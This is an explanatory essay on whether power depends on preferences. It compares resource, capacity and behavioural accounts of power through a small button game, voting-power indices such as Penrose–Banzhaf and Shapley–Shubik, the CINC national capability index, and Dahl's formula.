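# Does power depend on preferences? The capacity to harm and behavioural power

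## The question and a worked example

Power is a basic concept in political philosophy, sociology and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on several agents). Roughly, an agent has power if it can bring things about, and in particular if it can affect other agents. One long-running disagreement among theorists is about whether the amount of power an agent has depends on its own preferences or on those of other agents.

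Suppose two people own identical destructive devices, and nobody could stop either of them from setting theirs off. The first would do it on slight provocation. The second would never do it, and her neighbours know this. Do the two have equal power? They can do the same things, which is a reason to say yes. But the first owner's neighbours plan their days around him, while the second owner's neighbours hardly think about her device, which is a reason to say no.

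David Hume discussed this puzzle in 1739, in a passage that Napel and Widgrén (2005) quote in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. Hume, unarmed, watches an enemy walk past with a sword. The enemy could strike him, but Hume does not think he has fallen into the man's power, because fear of the magistrate is "as strong a restraint as any of iron". Hume's enemy holds back because someone else would punish him, whereas the gentle owner holds back because she does not want the harm. A reader could therefore agree with Hume about the swordsman and still think that the gentle owner's neighbours are in her power.

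Modern discussions usually start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) defined power as the probability that a person dealing with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He added that any personal quality or combination of circumstances might make this possible.

"Probability" is a translator's choice for Weber's word *Chance*. Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, thinks it is the best paraphrase, which means that power comes in degrees and has no sharp boundary with powerlessness. Baumann and Cramer, in *Power over the Minds of Others*, note that one might prefer "ability" or "chance", and that the usual English version drops a small German word, so "even despite resistance" would be closer. With "even" restored, the definition plainly covers people who meet no resistance.

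Whether the gentle owner has power depends on whether power is defined as an ability or a probability. If it is an ability, she has power, because she could cause an explosion over anyone's objection if she wanted to. If it is the probability that she will actually override her neighbours, she has none. The phrase "his own will" does not settle the question, because she has no will to blow anything up, and the parties disagree about whether to count the will she might have had instead.

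### The vocabulary

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. It doesn't measure whether the agent ought to want them. Baumann and Cramer distinguish preferences, which are fairly stable, from goals, which depend on both preferences and the circumstances as the agent sees them. Someone who likes walking when it's sunny and reading when it rains will change her goal with the weather, but her preferences will stay the same. Threats also change goals without changing preferences. A man who hands his wallet to a robber has a new goal, but he has always preferred losing his wallet to losing his life.

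A game form consists of the players, the actions open to them and the outcome of each combination of actions. It leaves out the players' preferences. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with introducing the concept explicitly in 1973, and recommends it for describing constitutions and voting procedures, where the rules fix which votes produce which result no matter who is voting. Adding preferences turns a game form into a game, so two different games can share one game form, as the games of the two device owners do.

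"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, and "power over" is the ability to affect another agent's conduct or fate. Baumann and Cramer treat power over others as a special kind of power to, one that requires an inequality between the parties. Not every inequality is enough, since being a better singer than someone doesn't give you power over them. An agent can also affect someone's fate without affecting their conduct, or the reverse. A sniper may kill someone without changing anything the victim does beforehand. A blackmailer may control what someone does for years without ever publishing the letters he threatens to release.

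Theorists have measured power in several ways, and the differences between three accounts matter most here:

- On the resource account, power is what an agent holds, such as money, weapons or votes. Anter traces to Thomas Hobbes the habit of treating power as a possession, and credits Weber with breaking it.
- On the capacity account, power is what an agent could bring about if it chose, whether or not it ever would. The philosopher Gilabert offers a definition of this kind, on which agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.
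- On the behavioural account, power is measured by what agents do, and get others to do, given the preferences they have.

*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) makes a related distinction between "potential power", A's ability to make promises or threats, and "actual power", the change in B's behaviour or welfare. These correspond only roughly to the capacity and behavioural accounts, because an agent can be able to do harm but unable to make a credible threat.

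### The button

The following two-person game has a fixed form and is small enough to solve completely. B moves first, and either pays A 3 or refuses. A sees what B has done and then either presses a button or leaves it alone. If A presses it, B loses 10, whether or not B has paid.

What changes is how A feels about pressing. For a peaceable A, pressing is worth −1, a mild distaste. For a destructive A it is worth +1. For a retaliatory A it is worth +1 after a refusal and −1 after a payment. All three like money equally well. Adding the payment to the value of pressing gives these utilities:

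| Outcome | B | Peaceable A | Destructive A | Retaliatory A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses, A does not press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses, A presses | −10 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays, A does not press | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B pays, A presses | −13 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose B knows for certain which A he faces, so bluffing is useless. To solve a game like this, we start with the last move and work out what A would do after a payment and after a refusal. We then work out what B would choose, given those responses. Game theorists call this backward induction.

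If B refuses to pay, the peaceable A compares 0 with −1 and does not press the button. If he pays, she compares 3 with 2 and again does not press it. B therefore loses 3 by paying and nothing by refusing, so he refuses.

The destructive A presses whether or not B pays, since she gets 4 rather than 3 if he pays and 1 rather than 0 if he refuses. B ends up with −13 if he pays and −10 if he refuses, so he refuses and A presses. He might gladly have paid 3 to avoid a loss of 10, but paying this A would not prevent the loss, because she would still prefer to press once she had the money.

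If B refuses to pay, the retaliatory A presses the button, because she gets 1 from pressing and 0 from refraining. If he pays, she refrains, because she gets 3 rather than 2. B now gets −3 if he pays and −10 if he refuses, so he pays, A doesn't press the button, and no harm occurs.

The same capacity therefore produces three patterns of behaviour. The retaliatory A gains most without ever pressing: she is paid 3, while the other two are paid nothing. It is safer to state her gain in money than in utility, because payments can be compared without assuming that a unit of utility means the same thing for agents with different tastes. A utility function alone does not guarantee that, so the final utilities of 3 for the retaliatory A and 1 for the destructive A may not be comparable.

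B decides whether to pay by comparing what A will do if he pays with what she will do if he refuses. The destructive A is certain to hurt him either way, and the peaceable A is certain not to, so he refuses both. He would also refuse an A who pressed only after a payment. Of the four ways in which A's response could depend on B's move, only retaliation gets B to pay.

The solution depends on whether A likes or dislikes pressing the button, not on how strongly. An A who disliked pressing by a hundredth of a unit would behave exactly like one who found it unthinkable. The A in the table never presses in this game, but she would if a third party offered her 2, so she is less firmly opposed to pressing than the gentle owner of the device was meant to be.

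The size of B's loss, by contrast, matters a good deal. B will pay a retaliatory A any sum below 10 to avoid losing 10, so A could demand much more than 3.

The three agents are equal on the resource account, since each owns one button, and on the capacity account, since each could inflict a loss of 10 or withhold it. The behavioural account separates them, but the result depends on which effects one counts. The retaliatory A changes what B does, while the destructive A greatly changes how B fares without changing what B does. *A mathematical theory of power* would credit both with actual power, because its definition includes behaviour "(or welfare)". It also quotes the economist Samuel Bowles's definition, on which A has power over B if she can affect B's actions in ways that further her own interests, by imposing or threatening sanctions, while B cannot do the same to her. If B knows A's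 type, only the retaliatory A meets this condition.

A alone decides whether B suffers the harm, and B alone decides whether money changes hands. No strategy of A's guarantees her a payment, because B can always refuse. A theorist could learn all this from the game form alone, but could not predict from it that one of the three agents ends up with 3.

### Whose preferences?

"Does power depend on preferences?" combines two questions: whether an agent's power depends on the agent's own preferences, and whether it depends on other people's. The button helps to separate them.

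The three solutions above vary only the preferences of A, the power holder. Other people's preferences matter too. Suppose A is still retaliatory, but B minds the harm much less, so that A pressing the button lowers his utility by 2 instead of 10. Paying still lowers it by 3, so he refuses, and A presses the button. A is as able and willing to harm B as before, but she has lost her power over his behaviour because his preferences have changed.

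A plainer case is a three-person committee that decides by majority. Each member has one vote, which settles the matter when the other two split. If the other two always agree, the third member's vote never settles anything, even though her rights under the rules and her own opinions are unchanged.

Braham and Holler (2005) answer no to both questions in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They argue that power is a generic ability to affect outcomes, so it belongs to a game form and never to a game. On their view, the three versions of A are equally powerful, regardless of what B minds.

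In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) argue that an agent's power depends on the other agents' preferences but not on her own. They hold the others' preferences fixed, vary hers, and call the set of outcomes that could result her menu. This distinguishes power from good fortune. The slave of a benevolent master, they observe, may live well but has no power. Their formal results cover only procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting preferences. The button game is not one of these, because a peaceable A who could pass as retaliatory would gain 3.

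Napel and Widgrén argue that an agent's power depends on both other people's preferences and the agent's own. Other people's preferences help determine which outcomes the agent can really choose between. The agent's own preferences matter less directly, through the way other people respond to them. Napel and Widgrén use the example of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi. What his oil money could buy abroad depended on what foreign governments believed he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he changed course, the American government changed its response.

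The button game has the same structure. If A is peaceable, B refuses to pay, and A chooses between harming him and leaving things as they were. If A is retaliatory, B pays, and A already has his 3 when she chooses between harming him and leaving him alone. A can harm B in both cases, but her preferences affect B's response and therefore the pair of outcomes she can choose from. Napel and Widgrén's position is thus milder than a flat claim that unwillingness cancels power, and they say explicitly that power concerns outcomes, not the utility an agent attaches to them.

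Napel and Widgrén's sharpest objection to Braham and Holler concerns the line between being unable and being unwilling. They say Braham and Holler would count a phobia as a real limit on what a person can do. If someone is too claustrophobic to take the lift, arriving by lift is not among her options, but it is if she avoids the lift only because she likes exercise. Strong aversion shades into phobia by degrees, however, and it is hard to believe that a person's power jumps at some point along the way. This is a good objection to any sharp line. It gives much less support to the claim that mild unwillingness takes power away, and the peaceable A, who would press for a fee of 2, is only mildly unwilling. The gentle owner of the device is a harder case, because someone who could not bring herself to set it off under any circumstances may be closer to the claustrophobe than to the person who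 avoids the lift for exercise.

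## Power as resources and power as ability

Resource accounts define power by what someone has, so they avoid the question of when unwillingness becomes inability. For example, a claustrophobe who cannot take the lift may still own the building. Holdings are also easier to observe than abilities or wishes, which helps scholars of international relations who want to compare every state over two centuries.

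### Counting soldiers and steel

The most widely used measure of this kind is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), produced by the Correlates of War Project, an academic group that collects data on wars and the states that fight them. The current edition, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022 and contains six figures for each state in each year: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption.

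The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains how the project scores a state's material capabilities. For each of the six indicators, the researchers divide the state's figure by the total for all states. A state with 300,000 soldiers in a world with 20 million gets a share of 0.015. They then average the state's six shares, weighting them equally. A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031, or about 3 per cent of the world's material capabilities. If a figure is missing, they average the remaining shares.

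One wrong figure can greatly change a country's score. An early edition had a typing error that gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000, when it had about one million. Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05 when the Correlates of War Project corrected the error. The choice of indicators also affects the scores. In the edition with data up to 2007, China scored about 0.20 for that year and the United States about 0.14, because China had far more people and made far more steel, and a country's share of the world's steel counts for as much in the average as its share of the world's military spending.

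The Correlates of War Project defines power as "the ability of a nation to exercise and resist influence", and treats material capabilities as one of the things power depends on. Its researchers do not claim to measure power itself. They were not trying to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war, and they report mounting evidence that capabilities and success differ in important ways. So they hold something like a capacity account, and use resources as evidence of power. Only readers who equate the score with power hold a resource account.

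They leave out location because it concerns the relation between two states and not the characteristics of one, though they grant that islands are easier to defend and landlocked states easier to invade. They also leave out the quality of political institutions and the competence of security officials because these affect how efficiently a state uses its material capabilities. Both decisions are reasonable if the aim is one number per country. But if power is the ability to influence somebody, the relation between the two parties is a large part of what we want to know.

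### Power over whom, and to do what?

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that a claim about power is incomplete unless it states or implies who is influencing whom and with respect to what. The "whom" is the domain of the power and the "what" is its scope. The claim "France is powerful" includes neither, so it is hard to know what would make it false.

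Baldwin thought that other scholars exaggerated how fungible power resources are, meaning how easily a holder can use a resource suited to one purpose for another. Money is very fungible, but a nuclear submarine that may deter an invasion may be no help in persuading an ally to lower a tariff. He also criticised treating military force as the "ultimate" basis of power, which makes sense only if force can do most of what other resources do.

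States with enormous resources sometimes lose to opponents with very few, an old puzzle that Baldwin suggested calling "the paradox of unrealized power". The Carnegie Endowment series that includes Kitchen's *Methods of National Power Analysis* starts from the observation that the United States has extraordinary resources of every kind and yet has struggled to achieve many of its aims abroad. The series asks what the country can "actually do with the power it has". Here "power" plainly means resources, because if it meant ability, the question would be trivial.

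When a well-armed state loses, it may have had the power to win but used it clumsily, or not cared enough to use all of it. Or it may never have had the relevant power. An army that can flatten any city may be unable to make the inhabitants of one city accept a government they hate. Baldwin's approach favours the second kind of explanation, which often resolves the paradox, because there was never much reason to expect resources suited to one task to accomplish another. But some states could have won and were unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. In those cases, a theorist has to decide whether the unwillingness reduces a state's power or only explains why the state didn't use it.

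Another response to the puzzle is to keep counting resources but count them better. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Beckley argues that population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) mislead because they are gross figures. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot, and governments have to spend money policing and protecting it. Beckley recommends subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets, which reveals weaknesses in countries such as China.

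Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough measure of net resources. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year, one with 10 inhabitants and the other with 50. Their GDPs are equal, but multiplying by GDP per person gives 1,000 and 200, so the country with fewer people to support counts as five times as strong. Beckley compared gross and net measures with the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two hundred years, and reports that the net measures predicted them more accurately.

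If that result holds up, anyone forecasting wars should prefer net resources to gross ones. But it doesn't answer Baldwin's objection, since winning wars is one purpose among many. Even a perfect forecast would show only that a certain resource is correlated with the ability to win.

### Forty-nine votes and one vote

Voting provides a cleaner test, because the rules determine exactly what each resource can do. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. On a resource account, the second shareholder is 49 times as powerful as the third.

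The standard measure of ability here is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965. A voter's index is the probability that their vote decides the result if every other voter independently votes yes or no with equal probability. With three voters, the other two can vote in four ways, and the index is the fraction of these in which the third voter's choice changes the result.

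The table gives the number of yes votes without and with each shareholder's support. A shareholder is decisive when that support raises the total from below 51 to 51 or more.

| Shareholder | Both others vote no | Only the larger of the others votes yes | Only the smaller of the others votes yes | Both others vote yes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 votes | 0 → 50 | 49 → 99, decisive | 1 → 51, decisive | 50 → 100, decisive | 3/4 |
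| 49 votes | 0 → 49 | 50 → 99, decisive | 1 → 50 | 51 → 100 | 1/4 |
| 1 vote | 0 → 1 | 50 → 51, decisive | 49 → 50 | 99 → 100 | 1/4 |

The holders of 49 votes and 1 vote are equally powerful, because either can supply the votes the largest shareholder lacks, and the two together can't pass anything without that shareholder.

Penrose originally described his measure differently, by how often a voter is on the winning side. A voter with no influence would still be on the winning side half the time by chance, so he looked at the excess over one half. The three shareholders can vote in eight ways, and the largest is on the winning side in seven of them and each of the others in five. Doubling the excess, as Penrose did in a later book, gives 2 × (7/8 − 1/2) = 3/4 for the largest and 2 × (5/8 − 1/2) = 1/4 for each of the others, which match the table. Felsenthal and Machover note that the two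 definitions always agree once the excess is doubled.

The gap between votes and ability is even clearer when shareholders trade shares. If the second shareholder sells 24 votes to the third, the holdings become 50, 25 and 25, and nobody's index changes. If the second instead sells a single vote to the first, the holdings become 51, 48 and 1. The first shareholder then decides everything, so the other two have an index of zero, even though the second still holds 48 votes.

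Weights are sometimes a better guide to power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, worried that the large states would have more than their proportionate power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted together. He was right that voting power need not be proportional to size, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that in this case it would have been almost exactly proportional. Penrose argued that, under certain conditions, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows. So counting resources can be a good way to estimate power when there are many holders and none is very large, but it goes wrong most easily when there are only a few.

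A second difficulty with measuring power by shares is that the shares can stay the same when every member's power changes. On a committee of three with one vote each, majority rule gives each member an index of 1/2, because the other two split in half of the cases. If the committee requires unanimity, each member is decisive only when both of the others vote yes, so the index falls to 1/4, but each member's share is still one third. Felsenthal and Machover make this complaint about the Shapley–Shubik index, a rival measure from 1954 that gives each member of such a committee the same value under either rule. The complaint also applies to the national capability index. If every state doubled its holdings of all six kinds of resource, every score would stay the same, although each state could do much more damage.

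The Penrose–Banzhaf index also makes a questionable assumption, that all combinations of votes are equally likely. Banzhaf said he was assuming nothing about how likely any combination was, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that he then had no justification for weighting them equally. Penrose gave a better defence, that nobody can easily predict the future decisions of an elected representative, so voting is "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter". This argument is reasonable when someone is designing a constitution for members who have not yet been elected, but much less convincing when the members have known each other for twenty years.

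### Power as a disposition

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss calls the mistake of equating power with votes or weapons the vehicle fallacy. Morriss thinks power is a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. Sugar is soluble because of its chemical structure, but its structure is not its solubility. To find out whether something is soluble, we have to ask what would happen if we put it in water. Similarly, a shareholder's votes are the vehicle of her power, and to find out what that power is, we have to ask what would happen if she used them.

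The opposite mistake is the exercise fallacy, which equates power with its use. A theorist who measures power only by counting who prevailed in past decisions is like a chemist who will not call sugar soluble until it has dissolved. If having power just meant using it, we also couldn't explain a successful action by saying that the agent had the power to do it, because that would only repeat that the action occurred.

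Morriss also distinguishes having an ability from being able to use it here and now, for which he revives the word "ableness". A good swimmer in the desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness, because there is no water. Similarly, if someone locks A out of the room with the button for an afternoon, she still owns the button and knows how to work it, but she has no opportunity to press it, so B is safe until the evening. Someone deciding whether B needs protection that afternoon should look at A's opportunities, but someone deciding whether A should own a button at all should look at her ability, because she will be able to press it again once the room is unlocked.

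Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* accommodates both, since it defines an agent as having power to the extent that, in given circumstances, it can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. Someone who can bring an outcome about but cannot prevent it does not determine whether it occurs. A can bring about harm to B and can also prevent it, so she meets the condition.

The phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees. In Gilabert's example, either of two players could win a competition, but one is more likely to win if both try. This is a probability of success, as in Weber's definition, but conditional on trying. The gentle owner of the explosive device will never try, but she would almost certainly succeed if she did, so on Gilabert's reading she is very powerful.

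The word "voluntarily" complicates her case if she truly could not bring herself to set the device off. Gilabert's definition includes power over oneself, such as the self-discipline that makes one person better than another at getting herself to act. One could then say that the gentle owner has power over the device but lacks the power over herself needed to use it. This is more precise than a flat yes or no, but it leaves open how much power she has over her neighbours, because that depends on both kinds of power.

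Gilabert proposes a list of questions to ask about any power, which separates several matters that other accounts combine. Its entries include the resources that enable an agent to exercise the power, the agent's degree of control, and the agent's reasons for wanting to use it. An agent may therefore have ample resources and a high degree of control but no reason to want to use the power.

### What an agent can force

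Game theorists have a stricter version of the capacity account, which they call effectivity. A group of one or more agents is effective for a set of outcomes if it can force the result into that set whatever the others do. Let g(s, t) be the outcome when the group follows plan s and everyone else follows plan t. The group is effective for a set X if it has a plan s such that g(s, t) is in X for every t. The definition uses only the game form.

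In the button example, A moves second and sees what B has done, so she has four plans. Each plan forces the result into a different set.

| A's plan | Outcomes that A forces the result into |
|---|---|
| Never press | B refuses and is unharmed, or pays and is unharmed |
| Always press | B refuses and is harmed, or pays and is harmed |
| Press only after a refusal | B refuses and is harmed, or pays and is unharmed |
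| Press only after a payment | B refuses and is unharmed, or pays and is harmed |

B can force the result to be one of the two outcomes in which he pays, or one of the two in which he refuses. Neither A nor B can force a single outcome alone, but together they can force any of the four. This holds whether A is peaceable, destructive or retaliatory. Even the peaceable A is effective for the third set in the table, which amounts to extortion, although she would never choose the plan that produces it.

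Now suppose that A has to choose without knowing whether B has paid. She can still press or not press, so she is still effective for harming him and for sparing him. But she can no longer make the harm depend on the payment, so the last two plans in the table are no longer available. B then has no reason to pay any of the three versions of A. A owns the same button but has lost an ability, because she has less information. The retaliatory A's profit in the original game therefore depends partly on an ability that the resource account leaves out, as well as on her preferences.

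Effectivity counts only what a person or group can guarantee. The shareholder with 50 votes can block any motion alone, while the shareholders with 49 and 1 can't force anything alone. Either of them can pass a motion with the largest shareholder, and the two can block one together. Effectivity therefore treats them alike, as the Penrose–Banzhaf index does, but looking only at what individuals can guarantee would make both seem powerless. The index assigns them power because it counts situations in which the others' votes happen to leave the decision to them.

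### What the account explains, and what it leaves out

The capacity account is attractive mainly because it explains why unused power is still power. A tyrant who hasn't yet jailed anyone can do so tomorrow, and his subjects have reason to care about that today. Gilabert also argues that a threat to kill or imprison someone can deter him only if he is convinced that the person making it can carry it out. Influence by threats therefore seems to rest on a capacity for physical force. Strictly, though, a threat requires only a belief in that capacity, and a convincing toy pistol works as well as a real one. But toy pistols would soon stop frightening people if nobody had real ones.

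The drawback is that an ability may never matter, because of what other people do. If the shareholders with 50 and 49 votes are sisters who always vote alike, the third shareholder's vote never changes the result, just like that of the committee member whose two colleagues always agree. Yet her index is still 1/4. Suppose instead that the holders of 49 votes and 1 vote detest each other and always vote on opposite sides. The largest shareholder then decides every motion, although her index is still only 3/4. Braham and Holler would say that the index is right to stay fixed, because it measures what the rules make possible. But anyone deciding which shareholder to lobby also needs to know who votes together and who votes against whom.

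A defender of the capacity account can try to meet this objection by counting the other shareholders' loyalties among the circumstances, which Gilabert's definition allows. The third shareholder then has no power over the result as things stand, but would gain some if the sisters quarrelled. However, the others' preferences now help to determine how much power an agent has, so the account no longer depends on the game form alone.

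In the button case, the repair makes A's power depend on her own preferences as well. B pays only if he expects A to retaliate otherwise. The peaceable A is physically able to retaliate, but B knows that she wouldn't, so she can determine whether he is harmed but not whether he pays.

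## Power as effects on what others do

Defenders of the behavioural account usually try to measure A's power by how she changes B's actions. Only the retaliatory A changes them, by getting B to pay. The word "behavioural" could also refer to A's own actions, but measuring her power by those would commit the exercise fallacy. It would also rank the destructive A first, since she alone presses the button.

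### Dahl's formula

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B act differently from how B would otherwise have acted. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight on.

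To measure this, he compared two probabilities. Let w be something A might do and x a possible response by B. The amount of A's power, which Dahl called M after the German *Macht*, is:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The professor's power over Jones therefore depends on the means he uses. Dahl called the professor's right to fail students the base of his power, and it has no effect on Jones until the professor uses it somehow.

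M can be negative. Dahl imagined a son who would otherwise stay at home on Saturday but always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that a father who understood this could get his way by asking for the opposite of what he wanted.

Dahl did not think M could rank everyone on one scale. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it impossible to say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that examinations and parking were comparable. We can compare two agents' Ms only if they are trying to get similar responses from similar people.

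A more serious objection is that M counts too many cases as power. Baumann and Cramer (2017), in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, imagine that A asks B the time and B tells her, but would have said nothing if she hadn't asked. M is then close to 1, about the same as for the professor's threat, but A hardly has power over B. They would reserve "power over" for the ability to secure cooperation from people who are unwilling at first.

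In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin defends Dahl against the related complaint that his definition includes accidental influence. Baldwin replies that to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose. This doesn't exclude the request for the time, which is deliberate, and Dahl himself said that M does not depend on A's intentions. So Baumann and Cramer are right that M measures influence in general. A theorist who wants to measure power more narrowly has to ask whether B was reluctant, which is a question about B's preferences.

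Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, asked that question about an armed sentry who orders three men to halt. The first, a soldier, halts because he believes in obeying sentries, and would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed. Bachrach and Baratz say the sentry has no power over him, although M would be 1 if the soldier halted only when ordered to. The second rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him dead. This is force rather than power, because he did not comply. The third wants to die and walks on so that the sentry will shoot him. He has power over the sentry, who fears punishment for neglecting his duty. By this standard, the destructive A uses force on B but has no power over him, however much she hurts him.

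### Why rival formulas disagree

Dahl's formula was one of several that appeared at about the same time. Riker compared it with a joint definition by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, and with definitions by the political scientist James March, the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the sociologist Georg Karlsson. He applied all five to a case in which three people have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing each other. An example would be a committee whose members vote in separate rooms.

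| Definition | What it measures | Power of each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | The chance of casting the vote that completes a majority | 1/3 |
| March | How far a person's choice narrows the range of outcomes | Equal, but without a number |
| Dahl | How much A's act changes the probability of B's response | 0 |
| Cartwright | The strongest pressure A can put on B, minus B's resistance | 0 |
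| Karlsson | The difference between the best and the worst A can do to B, in B's utility | 0 |

The three people have equal power on every definition, so in this example the definitions differ on how much power there is, not on who has more. Riker argues that they differ because Shapley and Shubik measure power over outcomes, as March mostly does, while Dahl, Cartwright and Karlsson measure power over people. Some outcome always occurs, so power over outcomes never disappears, and if one voter loses it the others gain it, whereas power over people can be absent altogether.

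Riker traced this difference to two ideas of causation. On the everyday idea, a cause is like a recipe. Heat causes iron to glow because we can make iron glow by heating it. Dahl's formula has this form because it gives A a way to get B to do x. On the stricter idea, the cause of an event is the full set of conditions necessary and sufficient for it. To explain a vote this way, we have to mention everyone who contributed to the result, whether or not anyone manipulated anyone else. Riker preferred the stricter idea and wanted a definition of power to match, though he admitted his first impulse was to banish the concept.

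Even measures of power over outcomes can give the same person different amounts of power. The shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes, who need 51 to pass a motion, can join the winning side one at a time in six orders. The largest shareholder supplies the deciding votes in four of these and each of the others in one, so their Shapley–Shubik powers are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Riker also tried counting everyone who had joined by the time the total reached 51. That counts the largest shareholder six times and each of the others four times, giving shares of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The largest shareholder therefore has four times as much power as either of the others on the Shapley–Shubik measure, but one and a half times as much on Riker's.

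Riker remarked that two measures could also move in opposite directions, because someone who becomes better able to punish people may cause them to unite against him. The button example shows that two measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose a peaceable A has a button that would leave B worse off by 10, and a retaliatory A has one that would leave him worse off by 5. Karlsson's measure gives them 10 and 5, because it depends on what each could do to B and not on what she wants to do. But B pays 3 to the retaliatory A and nothing to the peaceable A, so a measure of effects on B's conduct ranks the retaliatory A higher.

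Karlsson also assumed that the desire to use power grows in proportion to the power. If that were true, nobody could be like the gentle owner of a destructive device, and the disagreement between capacity and behavioural accounts would matter much less. Riker knew of no convincing evidence for or against the assumption.

### Getting from resources to outcomes

In international relations, the best-known use of the word "behavioural" comes from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who defined behavioural power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, and resource power as having the things that usually go with that ability. Their behavioural power differs slightly from what Dahl measured, because a state can sometimes get the outcome it wants without changing what anyone else does.

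Nye later called the step from resources to outcomes "conversion". A government with troops, money or a good reputation needs a strategy for turning them into results, and whether a strategy works can depend on the setting. In the button example, the retaliatory A gets a payment of 3 from having her button, while the peaceable A gets nothing. They are equally skilful and in the same circumstances, so conversion also depends on what A wants, or at least on what B thinks she wants.

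Nye is better known for the idea of soft power, the ability to get others to want what you want. He said that countries do this by framing the agenda, persuading and attracting. Baumann and Cramer argue that most of his examples don't fit his definition. If a delegation keeps a topic out of a meeting, the other delegates may still want what they wanted before. If A convinces B with a good argument, B has used his own ability to recognise that it is good, and it is hard to see why A has power over him. Many people admire successful companies, but those who copy a company's methods often hope to drive it out of business.

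These are good objections to Nye's claim that soft power works by changing preferences. They would matter less to someone who cared only about what B does, not how A changed it. But that view implies that winning an argument and making a threat do not differ in kind. This is hard to accept for the same reason it is hard to accept that asking someone the time is an exercise of power.

### The formula and the button

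Dahl required A to act before B responds. In the button game A moves last, so pressing the button cannot be the act that gets B to pay. Suppose that A may speak first, and let w be her statement that she will press the button unless B pays. B already knows which A he is facing, so he pays the retaliatory A whether or not she speaks, and M = 1 − 1 = 0. The other two get nothing either way, so M = 0 − 0 = 0. All three score 0, so the formula does not capture the retaliatory A's influence.

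We get a better answer if we let w be the fact that A has a working button. B pays the retaliatory A if she has one and would not pay if she had none, so M = 1 − 0 = 1. M is still 0 for the other two. This departs from Dahl's definition, because a button is part of the base of A's power and not an act, but it keeps his comparison with what B would otherwise do.

M now depends on B's preferences, and falls to 0 even for the retaliatory A if B minds the harm less than the payment.

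It also depends on what B believes about A's preferences. Suppose B thinks A is retaliatory with probability r and destructive with probability d. If he pays, he loses the payment of 3 and expects to lose another 10d, because a destructive A will press anyway. If he refuses, he expects to lose 10r + 10d, because either type would press. He therefore pays if 10r is greater than 3, or r is above 0.3. If eight of ten people in B's position put r above 0.3, A gets eight payments and M is 0.8.

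A's real preferences do not enter this calculation. If B thinks a peaceable A has an even chance of being retaliatory, he pays her, and M is 1. Bachrach and Baratz describe people in B's position, who grudgingly do what they think someone wants and then find that he never meant to punish them. In their opposite case, Indian protesters defied the British by sitting on railway tracks. The British had the means to remove them by force, but the threat failed because the protesters knew that the British valued human life more than obedience.

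Strictly speaking, A's power on the behavioural account depends on her reputation, and on her preferences only to the extent that B can discover them. He may never discover them, because A leaves the button alone once he has paid, whether she is peaceable or retaliatory. His experience therefore gives him no reason to stop paying.

### Obeying in advance

The retaliatory A shows that someone can change B's behaviour without doing anything an observer could see. People adjust their conduct to how they expect others to respond, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. After the Second World War, for example, Finland kept its independence but took care not to challenge the Soviet Union. A historian who looked only for Soviet orders would miss much of the Soviet influence.

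Anticipation can also make people seem more powerful than they are. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an American president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, but this is no evidence that he has power over Congress, and if anything, Congress has influenced him.

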